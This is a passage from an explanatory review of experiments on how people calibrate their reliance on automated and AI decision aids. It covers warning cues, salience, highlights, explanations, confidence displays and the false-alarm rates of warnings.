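The drone experiments seem to contradict an earlier study of pilots, in which a continuous cue worked well. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

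Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working. Unlike the drone experiments, McGuirl and Sarter's study therefore provides evidence about pilots' beliefs as well as their behaviour.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments made different comparisons. McGuirl and Sarter compared pilots who had an updated display with pilots who did not. Okamura and Yamada gave everyone the gauge, so we can't tell how people would have behaved without it. The group with no warning might have inspected, say, 10% of checkpoints by hand in the storm instead of 22%. The experiment shows that a lot of overreliance can remain when people have a gauge, but not that the gauge is useless.

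Practice probably explains part of the rest, because a gauge reading means little to people until they have seen what tends to follow it. The pilots were experts and had 28 approaches in which to learn what the display meant, while the drone's gauge changed once, a few minutes into an unfamiliar game. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people might have learned to use the gauge in a longer experiment. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better over repeated trials at predicting from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right.

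Feedback may matter even more. A pilot who treats the wrong kind of icing soon finds that the aircraft isn't recovering, and a low confidence reading then gives a reason to try something else. Participants in the drone experiment could compare the drone's verdict with the photograph, but nobody told them whether the verdict was right. They also had little to lose, whereas an instructor pilot takes a stall seriously even in a simulator. Neither experiment varied practice, feedback or stakes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

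Another explanation, from Okamura and Yamada, is that people who over-trust automation need new evidence to stop, but can't get it until they change their behaviour. A triggered cue would prompt that change. This argument fits underreliance better than overreliance. Someone who inspected a checkpoint by hand never found out what the drone would have reported, but someone who pressed Auto saw both the drone's verdict and the road, and could have spotted the potholes it missed.

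More recent work doesn't support preferring triggered cues in general either. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence significantly improved how well they matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy, while explanations and feedback on their own confidence did little.

### Does it help to show a warning only at the right moment?

The drone experiments can't isolate the effect of timing, because the triggered cues also differed from the gauge in content. A proper test would show one group the warning all the time and another group the same warning only when the rule triggered it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) made this kind of comparison with AI advice. No direct replication of the drone experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

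Participants answered 30 questions each, with advice from a simulated AI, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after every question. Some were laypeople answering science questions and others were doctors diagnosing written cases. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The AI gave one group reasons why its answer might be wrong, but only after a trust rating of 9 or 10. Another group saw such reasons every time.

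At those moments of high trust, the selective version reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% compared with no added reasons, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20%. The constant version helped less, and with an overconfident AI, people at high trust did worse with it than with no added reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining objections they see every time. That seems likely, but they tested the selective version for significance against no intervention, not against the constant version, and each group had only 20 to 30 people.

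Their trigger also required asking people how much they trusted the AI after every question, which would be tiresome in real work. They tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI instead, but none of their methods accurately identified moments of high trust. Okamura and Yamada's rule treats each choice as evidence of trust, so people don't have to be asked, but it can only react after someone has relied on the aid at least twice.

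A different approach is to predict whether a cue will make any difference before showing it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, criticise the drone rule for counting a person's past choices while ignoring what the tasks were and where the person had seen the AI fail. Their program uses a model trained on other people's choices to predict the probability *r* that the person will hand the next task to the AI. It makes one prediction with the cue and one without it, and compares each with the AI's chance of success, *a*. The gap to be reduced is

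|*r* − *a*|.

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of succeeding, and a person would hand it the task 70% of the time without a cue and 40% of the time with one. The cue reduces the gap between how often the person hands over the task and the AI's chance of success from 40 points to 10, so it is worth showing. If the person would hand over the task only 35% of the time without a cue, the cue can close a gap of 5 points at most, and the program can leave it out. A designer decides how large the improvement must be to justify interrupting someone.

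Fukuchi and Yamada tested this on CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out bots. For each of 60 images, participants chose whether to read it themselves or leave it to an AI that could read only about half of them. The cue was the AI's confidence for that image. When a program left out cues at random, the fewer cues participants saw, the less well their choices matched the AI's abilities. When the model selected which cues to leave out, showing fewer cues had little effect.

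That means fewer interruptions, but it doesn't show that selective cues work better than constant ones. Training the model for this one task also required choices from 151 people, and the model still predicted choices correctly only about 82% of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada did not assign people to the two conditions at random, because those same 151 people saw the random cues and a later group of 52 tested the model.

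### What can detect the failure?

Both the drone rule and the prediction model require an estimate of how likely the aid is to be right. This was easy to get in the storm because the experimenters had set the accuracy themselves. For use outside experiments, Okamura proposes estimating the aid's success rate from models of its sensors and algorithms, and the person's success rate from practice runs or the conditions of the task. The method also requires a task that either the person or the aid could do, with repeated choices between the two.

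If a system can calculate that it is doing worse than its user would, it arguably shouldn't offer Auto at all. Withdrawing Auto during the storm would have prevented every case of overreliance there, including those the warning sentence didn't prevent. A warning makes more sense when the system's estimates are rough, or when the person has reasons for using Auto that the system can't measure.

Speed is one such reason, since Auto was quicker than inspecting by hand. A participant who knew that the drone was no better than chance, but wanted to finish sooner, would still have counted as over-trusting. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's success rate by a factor *γ*, which is below 1 for people who would rather not do the task by hand. With *γ* = 0.5, a manual success rate of 86% counts as 43%, which is below the drone's 50%, so the program would give no warning. But someone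 has to choose *γ*, and a value low enough to prevent warnings when people take a sensible shortcut will also prevent them when people are careless.

A triggered cue is most practical when a sensor can detect the cause of failure, such as darkness or a lost signal. The GPS unit on the *Royal Majesty* had detected its own failure, so a program could have warned the officers each time they plotted a position from it. The diagnostic aid in Manzey's experiments is a harder case because it gave its wrong diagnosis the same way as its correct ones. Neither method triggers a warning when an aid is wrong but its estimated reliability hasn't dropped. A second source of information could then supply the trigger. On the *Royal Majesty*, a program that compared the GPS position with Loran-C could have sounded an alarm as the two moved apart, without identifying which was wrong.

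## Does a more noticeable warning work better?

A more noticeable warning helps people who would otherwise miss it, but people can notice a warning and still not act on it. In the drone experiment, the red sign and the cartoon face both appeared beside the button people had just pressed, and neither reliably increased manual inspections. When the aid's own output is the strong signal, it can do harm by drawing people away from the evidence that the aid is wrong.

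### What makes a cue stand out?

Salience is how strongly a cue draws attention against its surroundings. A red light is salient on a grey panel but not among other red lights. In *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021) used several sources of salience to design six marks that point out hazards in dashboard-camera videos. A red box contrasted in colour with grey roads and green plants. A frame of black and white stripes contrasted in brightness with any background, and a second version flashed. One ring expanded, because people tend to notice things that seem to be approaching them, and another contracted. The sixth mark was a flashing red dot, which the researchers expected to be the least salient.

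The researchers compared the marks in pairs, with 20 people in each comparison. They measured how much faster people located a hazard when the mark was on it than when the mark was on something harmless. A mark's score therefore rises as much from slowing people down when it is wrong as from speeding them up when it is right. The expanding ring scored highest, but no mark differed significantly from the one it was paired with. Once a mark is easy to see, refining it further may matter little, though comparisons with 20 people could easily miss a modest difference.

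How noticeable a cue is also depends on its position and which sense it uses. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, but they are good at noticing movement and changes in brightness at the edge of vision. Heavy workload and stress can narrow the area from which they take in visual information. People also detect a signal more often, and respond faster, when it comes through the sense they expect.

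The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues combined several of these influences in a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In a simplified form, each place a person could look at gets a score:

*A* = *S* − *EF* + *EX* + *V*

Here *S* is the salience of whatever is there, *EF* is the effort of looking, *EX* is how much the person expects to find something new, and *V* is how much that information matters. The full model also gives each term a weight. A place's share of the person's attention is its score divided by the total for all places.

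Suppose an operator has a manual task that scores 14 and a gauge that shows whether the automation is working. The numbers below are invented:

| Gauge position | Operator's experience | *S* | *EF* | *EX* | *V* | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | No failures so far | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 22% |
| Centre | No failures so far | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 33% |
| Edge | Several failures | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 36% |

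Moving the gauge to the centre helps, but in this example an operator who has learned to expect failures looks at it even more often when it is at the edge.

### Does it help to move the display to the centre?

In early experiments on monitoring automation, the automated task was always at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so people might have missed failures only because they had to look away from their work. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, put the automated task in the centre instead. Twelve nonpilots tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while watching for failures in an automated system. Each completed four half-hour sessions over two days.

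The six participants whose automation stayed at 87.5% reliability monitored it poorly, even though it was in the centre of view. The other six, whose automation alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability, did not have this problem. That fits the model, since people who have seen reliability drop have a reason to expect more failures. But alternating automation also fails more often, so these participants may have benefited from practice as well as from the variation. The groups were tiny, and the comparison with a display at the edge depends on earlier experiments. A central position could still have reduced poor monitoring, though it clearly didn't eliminate it.

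Other attempts to find a better position have had mixed results. In *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation*, eleven pilots gained no clear benefit when the display for an automated targeting task was next to one with a similar function. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared search aids in the centre of an augmented-reality headset's display with aids 12.6 degrees lower. Position made no overall difference to speed or accuracy, perhaps because the lower aids required only a small eye movement.

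Warden (2024) found in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* that people searching a virtual scene did better with a map 20 degrees below their line of sight than with a central map, which covered part of the scene.

### Can touch succeed where a display fails?

A signal that doesn't require people to look at it avoids some of these problems. Cockpit automation can change modes without a command from the pilot, for example because of a sensor reading, and pilots often miss the change. They have to look directly at the standard indicator, a small panel that names the current mode.

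*Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* summarises two studies in which Sarter's group tried other signals on instructor pilots in a desktop simulator. In the first study, some pilots had a more conspicuous version of the panel, and others had a strip across the bottom of both screens that they could see out of the corner of their eye. In the second, small devices vibrated on the pilot's wrist. All these signals helped pilots detect more of the unexpected changes, and the pilots did no worse at following their flight path or spotting other aircraft.

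Touch cues worked best. Pilots with vibrating devices detected nearly all the changes, even during the most demanding flying task, while pilots with peripheral visual signals still missed many. In *Good Vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) found that detection improved whether vibration replaced the visual signal or accompanied it. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots*, pilots responded to one event in about two seconds with vibration, compared with five with visual signals alone. They responded about one second faster with vibration to most other events.

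The signals could also show which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. The visual signals used different colours, and pilots confused the two kinds only once in 576 changes. The vibrations were on the inner or outer wrist, and pilots got 7 of 168 changes wrong, or about 4%. The visual signals were therefore very easy to interpret once pilots saw them. In a follow-up study, however, Sarter's group found that people missed more of these signals against a moving background of similar colours, as on many cockpit screens.

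Vibration cues can also go unnoticed. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm that received it, for instance to move the controls, and Sarter warns that an aircraft's own vibrations could mask the signal. These pilots also had to detect mode changes as part of their task, so they had some reason to expect one. Pilots on a routine flight might miss more of the vibrations.

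Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, but they can still fail to notice it. Someone absorbed in a demanding visual task may not register an alarm they would normally hear easily, a failure researchers call inattentional deafness. Extra volume helps if engine noise is masking the alarm, but it may do less if the person's attention is elsewhere. A listening task can also delay a response. In an experiment by Latorella, cited by Sarter, people took longer to acknowledge an interruption while listening than while reading a display, because they couldn't go back to speech they had missed. A brief sound also can't be checked later. On the *Royal Majesty*, anyone who missed the GPS unit's one-second chirp had only the small letters on its screen to go by.

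### What if the aid's output is the strongest signal?

A warning or raw data has to compete for attention with the aid's output, which designers often make as noticeable as they can. To measure what happens when such output is wrong, Warden and colleagues asked 56 students to find objects made of coloured toy blocks in a room that held 48 of them. Before each search, the students studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched either unaided or with one of three highlights in a headset: an arrow that pointed to the object, a map of the room with the object marked, or a picture of the target that stayed in view.

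The highlights were always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half, whom the experimenters had warned not to rely on them fully. When the highlights were wrong, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or map indicated a similar object that differed in features such as colour and shape. The picture still showed the true target, and the correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present".

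Without a highlight, students were right on 65% of trials. The arrow saved them about 10 seconds per search. In the group with imperfect highlights, students were right 89% of the time when the arrow was correct but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%, and students took longer than with no highlight. (The paper gives 57% as the share correct with a wrong picture, but that is the share of errors.) Students were faster with the map than with no highlight, though slower than with the arrow, and a wrong map was about as harmful as a wrong arrow.

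The arrow's errors were dramatic, but the arrow was still slightly better on average. With 17% of highlights wrong, these figures give about 76% correct answers for the arrow and 74% for the picture. If *q* is the share of highlights that are wrong, the two are equal when

89(1 − *q*) + 13*q* = 80(1 − *q*) + 43*q*,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.23. Above that error rate, the picture would produce more correct answers. This calculation assumes that people would follow the arrow just as readily if it were wrong more often, which is doubtful. It also treats all errors as equally serious. A soldier who needs to avoid firing at the wrong vehicle might prefer the picture at a much lower error rate.

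Students had to look directly at an object to select it, so those who followed a wrong arrow were looking at the evidence that contradicted it. Like the Berlin students who opened every necessary reading, they followed the aid anyway. They took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, so some may have sensed a problem. But they had to compare the object with a fading memory, while students with the picture could check it feature by feature. Salience alone therefore can't explain the difference between the highlights. The picture left students to search for themselves and helped them check what they found.

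*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes a cleaner comparison, a 1993 study by Krupinski and colleagues in which people looked for tumours in medical images with suspicious areas marked. With a full circle, people found more tumours inside the marked area than with a dashed circle or a pair of bars, but fewer outside it. The marks all meant the same thing, so both effects probably came from how noticeable the full circle was.

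### How does a highlight hide what is outside it?

Müller and colleagues tracked people's eyes in two experiments with 30 participants each. Participants inspected photographs of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, for a single small defect. A simulated AI first classified each mould as faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed defect. On some trials, the AI was right that the mould was faulty but the box was in the wrong place.

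| Experiment | Position of the box | Errors without box | Errors with box | Looked at defect without box | Looked at defect with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | On the defect | 19% | 5% | 86% | 98% |
| First | Elsewhere | 17% | 27% | 86% | 76% |
| Second | On the defect | 33% | 2% | 74% | 94% |
| Second | Elsewhere | 29% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The second experiment used only the hardest type of defect, and the box had larger effects in both directions. When the box was misplaced, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6. The share of trials on which they looked at the defect fell by 21 percentage points and their error rate rose by 25, so most of the extra errors probably came from defects they never looked at. With the arrow, by contrast, people looked at the evidence but didn't act on it.

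The AI had correctly said that the mould was faulty, but these people checked the misplaced box, found intact chocolate, and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. The box led them to reject good advice rather than blindly follow the AI. In the second experiment, the error rate was about as high with a misplaced box (54%) as when the AI missed the defect altogether (51%), so the box largely cancelled the benefit of a correct verdict. Over all trials, however, the boxes roughly halved errors, from 24.3% to 12.5%, even though the AI's verdict or its box was wrong on 30% of trials.

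Attentional tunnelling means staying with one source of information for too long and missing something important elsewhere. It can happen even when a highlight is correct. Warden describes earlier experiments in which Yeh, Wickens and colleagues had people search for military targets with a head-mounted display. Highlighting the expected targets drew people's attention away from a rarer and more important one, a nuclear weapon, which was not highlighted.

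Warden looked for the same effect in three experiments, using a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. In all three, people missed the important target somewhat more often when a routine target was highlighted, but the difference wasn't significant even after she combined the results (*p* = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more. So the effect may be small or absent in tasks like these, but the experiments don't rule out an effect large enough to matter if the missed object were a pedestrian.

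Warden also tested pairs of highlights, such as one showing the general direction and another marking the exact object. People searched faster with two highlights than with one, but they made slightly more errors with two when the highlights were wrong.

### When is extra salience worth having?

People who are already looking for trouble don't need a striking cue. Ordinary gauges were enough for Skitka's students who had no aid. A noticeable cue helps most when someone is busy and expects the automation to keep working, because that person has little reason to look and may miss a weak cue, however informative it is. But a brighter object wouldn't have helped the students who selected the wrong one while looking straight at it, because they needed a better way to compare it with the target.

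A designer who adds a strong signal also has to decide whether it should point at anything. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, in which 100 people watched videos of near-collisions and pressed a key to say whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In some videos, a red bar flashed along the bottom of the picture as the hazard began, but didn't show where it was. In others, the expanding ring appeared around an object, which was the hazard only half the time.

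| Signal | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 542 ms |
| Bar | 85% | 481 ms |
| Ring on the hazard | 88% | 479 ms |
| Ring on another object | 76% | 600 ms |

The bar sped people up as much as a correct ring did. People gave slightly more right answers with a correct ring than with the bar, but a wrong ring lowered accuracy by 11 points compared with no signal. People also took 121 milliseconds longer with a wrong ring than with a correct one, and a car on a motorway travels about 3.7 metres in that time.

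The comparison is somewhat biased towards the bar, because the bar always appeared at the right moment, while the ring was often wrong. A bar that flashed when nothing was happening would cause problems too, especially if people learned to ignore it. Still, a system can often detect that something is wrong before it can tell where. On the *Royal Majesty*, comparing GPS with Loran-C would have given that kind of warning. In that situation, a strong signal that prompts people to check is safer than one that directs them to an answer.

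## What makes a cue usable once it has been noticed?

A cue is more usable the more easily a person who has noticed it can understand it, check it and decide what to do. The GPS unit on the *Royal Majesty* displayed an accurate cue that was hard to use. An officer who saw "DR" on its screen would have known that the position was an estimate, but not how far off it might be or where to find a better one.

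A cue's usability has four parts that a designer can test separately. The messages below are invented examples of what the ship's bridge system could have displayed.

| Property of the cue | Poor message | Better message | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the doubtful output | "Navigation fault" | "GPS position on chart is unreliable" | Ask people which readings they would still use |
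| Gives a reason people can judge | "Position quality: 40%" | "No satellite signal for 30 hours. Position estimated from speed and heading" | Mix sound reasons with unsound ones and see whether people can tell them apart |
| Makes checking cheap | "Verify position" | "Loran-C position is 15 miles west of GPS", with both marked on one chart | Time the check and count how many people finish it |
| Points to the next action | "Use caution" | "Plot from Loran-C until GPS signal returns" | Measure the time to the first correct action |

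General advice to be careful seems to achieve little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust in an aid was inappropriate, a program prompted them to take their time and check the display carefully. The prompt didn't make them more accurate, but showing more of the aid's reasoning did. It was better timed than Skitka's constant "Verify" prompt, but it still didn't specify what to look for. The sentence that worked in the drone experiment at least specified which choice to reconsider.

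A reason also has to mean something to the person who reads it. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) modelled a search task in which an automated assistant's arrow was right 70% of the time. To help people judge the arrow, the screen could show the number of sensors and the age of the data. In the model, people remember what they saw, what they chose and how it turned out, and they predict the next outcome from similar memories. A new operator has no memories of what happens when the data are old, so they may ignore or misread that cue.

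### When is a check worth the effort?

People sometimes decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this choice explains much overreliance on AI, and that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. They describe the weighing of costs and benefits in words. One way to write it is to add two terms to the earlier rule that the chance of an error, *p*, times its cost, *L*, must exceed the effort of a check, *c*:

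*p* × *v* × (*L* − *w*) > *c*.

Here *v* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *w* is the work of finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. The formula leaves out the risk of rejecting good output by mistake. Each property in the table changes one term. Identifying the doubtful output raises *p* for that output, giving a reason that people can judge raises *v*, making the check easier lowers *c*, and stating a clear next action lowers *w*.

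Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five, a check reveals nine in ten of its errors, and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Finding the right answer without the AI takes effort that the person values at 10 cents. The expected gain from checking is then 0.2 × 0.9 × (50 − 10) = 7.2 cents, so a check is worthwhile if it feels like 4 cents' worth of effort but not if it feels like 12. If a cue indicates that this answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, the gain rises to 18 cents and even the 12-cent check is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns only 1 cent, no check is worthwhile, because the person wouldn't bother to find the right answer even after discovering an error.

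### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the main task.

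In the first experiment, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in mazes with 10 or 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no effect in the small mazes, where solving one takes about as little effort as tracing the path, but they had expected an effect in the medium ones.

The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but participants had to follow them step by step on the maze. People overrelied more with written directions than with highlights, and about as much as those who had no explanation. In the fourth experiment, 114 people overrelied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the fifth, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the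 mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to read.

The third experiment has the most striking result but the weakest evidence. It added two new displays for the hardest mazes. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For 15 others, it continued beyond the wall in blue. Nobody in the group that saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion, while the display that stopped at the wall wasn't clearly better than the ordinary highlights.

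Those 15 people faced three wrong suggestions each, or 45 in all, so a true error rate of a few per cent could easily have produced no errors. The experiment was exploratory, and its comparison groups came from the two earlier experiments. The blue line also required a program that could detect when a path crossed a wall, and such a program could simply withhold the wrong answer. The result therefore shows how people respond to a nearly perfect warning and is less informative about explanations from an AI that can't detect its own mistakes.

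### Is a reason more useful than a confidence figure?

A confidence figure, like a phrase of doubt in a chatbot's answer, can show users which output to check, but it doesn't help them check it. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has compared confidence figures with fuller explanations in a simulation of uncrewed air, land and water vehicles.

For each mission, students chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The weighting of these factors changed with each mission. Symbols on a map marked conditions that changed the vehicles' scores on these factors, such as rain on a vehicle's route. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles. When its proposal was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect.

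In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, a basic display showed students how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, bar charts also showed the conditions it had considered and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so students could compare its calculation with the map. About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

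| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | *d′* | Time per correct decision | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 11.9 s | 4.6 |
| Basic with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 11.4 s | 4.5 |
| Full reasons | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 10.7 s | 4.3 |
| Full reasons with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 10.7 s | 4.2 |

(One of the paper's summary tables has the acceptance rates for the basic and full displays the wrong way round.)

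The full reasons improved students' decisions and made them faster, but hardly changed how often students accepted wrong advice. Nearly all the benefit came from accepting more of the right advice. The display was clearly better overall, but disappointing as a way to reduce overreliance.

The confidence labels had no overall effect, although students used them. When the Recommender's advice was labelled somewhat confident, students rejected 74% of the wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was labelled highly confident. But they also accepted less of the right advice (87% compared with 91%), took longer (12.0 seconds compared with 10.3) and reported a slightly higher workload. Their *d′* was about the same under both labels, so the lower-confidence label made them more suspicious without making them better at finding errors.

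Lack of practice or feedback may have made the drone gauge less effective, but it can't easily explain this result. The students had learned what the labels meant and got feedback after every mission. A better explanation is that the labels could improve accuracy only a little. In practice missions without the Recommender, students who later saw the labels were right 82% of the time. If they had followed all highly confident advice and made the other decisions themselves with the same accuracy, they would have been right about 86% of the time. With the basic display and the labels, they were right about 83% of the time.

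A confidence display should be more useful when it shows a larger gap between the aid and the person. That might be why it helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, although many reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, some of which was right. Confidence estimates brought no benefit in the collision-avoidance task of *Transparent systems, opaque results*.

A reason's usability depends more on how much work it leaves to the reader than on how much information it contains. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) showed some students only the aid's final score for each factor and others the calculation as well. Students who saw the calculation took 15.7 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 19.9 for those who saw only the final scores, and rated their workload lower, at 53 out of 100 instead of 59. Someone who can see the steps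 can check them against the map instead of redoing the sum. But students with neither display were faster still, at 14.2 seconds, so even a clear reason takes time to read.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* had compared the same two kinds of display in 2023 and found similar savings in time and workload. Seeing the calculation helped students make good use of an aid that was right only 65% of the time. When the aid was right 90% of the time, however, students rejected about as much of its wrong advice with the calculation (65%) as without it (67%).

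### Do people open the reasons when they need them?

If people skip reasons because reading them takes effort, they should choose to see them when a decision is difficult or important. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between the basic and the full display for each mission. The full display appeared without delay, but students chose it for only 41% of missions across the two experiments. It was never chosen by 12 of 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of 88 in the second.

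The first experiment supports only half of the cost-benefit account. Students had rated the missions for which they chose the full display as harder, at an average of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. But they did not choose it significantly more often for high-risk missions (40%) than for low-risk ones (37%), even though mistakes on high-risk missions reduced their bonus more. The higher pay in the maze experiment did change people's behaviour, so perhaps the students' penalty was too small or too indirect to matter to them.

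Letting people choose whether to open the aid's reasons didn't improve accuracy, and in the first experiment it increased workload. People can judge only how difficult a mission looks, so they might not open the reasons when a mission looks easy but the aid has made a mistake. Designers therefore shouldn't put important evidence behind a button.

### Should a cue point to a place?

A cue that marks where to look makes checking easier if it marks the right place. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared two aids for screening luggage. The direct aid drew a green circle around a possible target. The indirect aid drew a green border around the whole image to indicate that there was a target somewhere in it.

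People relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border. Making the circle more reliable also improved their performance, but making the border more reliable hardly helped. This makes sense because someone who sees the border still has to find the target, however reliable the border is. People who had used the circle spent longer looking at targets, and after Goh removed the aids, those who had used the more reliable circle had the largest advantage over people who had never had an aid.

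The circle and the border were the aid's own output, so they show how much a location helps rather than how well a warning works. Müller and colleagues' chocolate moulds allow a similar comparison, between the AI's verdict alone and the verdict with a box. Let *m* be the share of boxes in the wrong place when the AI is right that a mould is faulty. In their second experiment, the error rates with and without a box are equal when

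2(1 − *m*) + 54*m* = 33(1 − *m*) + 29*m*,

which gives *m* ≈ 0.55. Pointing to a place would therefore reduce errors even if nearly half the boxes were misplaced, assuming that people used them in the same way. In Wolfe and colleagues' road videos, the same calculation gives a limit of only about 0.25. People had to respond to those hazards within a fraction of a second, which left little time to recover from looking at the wrong object.

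A direct indication is therefore better when the system usually locates the problem correctly and people have time to look elsewhere. A designer could combine a direct indication with a general alert by marking a likely place and telling people to check the other places too.

### Can a clear reason mislead people?

A reason that is easy to read may persuade people even when it is wrong. If people accept advice just because it comes with a reason, showing reasons should make them accept more of both right and wrong advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that several studies have found this pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment from 2025 in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. People overrelied less when the answers cited sources, or when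 a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies.

People given written maze directions overrelied about as much as people given no explanation. The full display also made little difference in the 2024 vehicle experiment, where students accepted 27% of wrong advice with it and 28% without it. The evidence is less reassuring in the first experiment where students could choose their display. When the experimenters assigned the display, the full version increased acceptance of right advice from 88% to 92%, but the students' average response bias implies that acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from roughly 28% to 33%, though this second increase wasn't statistically significant. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller reasons made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. But Tatasciore and colleagues' combined analysis of the Australian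 group's own vehicle experiments found that fuller reasons improved accuracy overall.

The difference probably depends on whether people can see an error in the reason. A line through a maze wall is plainly wrong. But when the Recommender left a condition out of its calculation, the condition's symbol was missing from the bar chart, and people easily overlook missing signs, as the pilots did with their engine fire. A green outline also marked the vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, and it could mark the wrong one. A display that put a red symbol beside every condition on the map but not in the calculation might help people reject more wrong advice. The system could add these symbols without determining which vehicle was better, because it would only need to detect a mismatch between its inputs and its calculation.

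Another possible remedy is to give people evidence without a verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation to judge whether an AI's answers were true. Both made judging more efficient without reducing overall accuracy, but people missed more of the AI's errors when the explanation also recommended a decision.

Gegoff and colleagues tested a stronger version of this remedy by removing the aid's recommendation for half the missions. Without it, students recognised slightly more often whether the aid's information was accurate (94% compared with 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% compared with 89%). The aid recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions, so its advice was useful even if it made students a little less careful. Removing the recommendation would make more sense if the aid were wrong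 more often, or if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

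## How accurate must a warning be before people act on it?

A warning can be worth checking even if it is false most of the time. Whether people check it depends partly on how many false alarms they have had and how easy it is to check.

### Why are most warnings of rare failures false?

Suppose an aid fails once in 200 uses. A warning goes off for 90% of the failures, but also for 5% of the uses where nothing is wrong. In 10,000 uses there are 50 failures, and the warning catches 45 of them. It also goes off about 498 times while the aid is working properly. Only 45 of the 543 warnings are true, which is a PPV of about 8%. In general,

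PPV = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)],

where *b* is how often the aid fails, *h* is the share of failures the warning catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, *f* matters far more than *h*. A warning that caught every failure would still have a PPV of only 9%, but cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise the PPV to about 47%.

Few people can work out unaided how likely a warning is to be real. Schuler's doctoral thesis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians how likely a patient with a positive test was to be ill. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. An operator would probably understand "one in twelve of these warnings is real" more easily than a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

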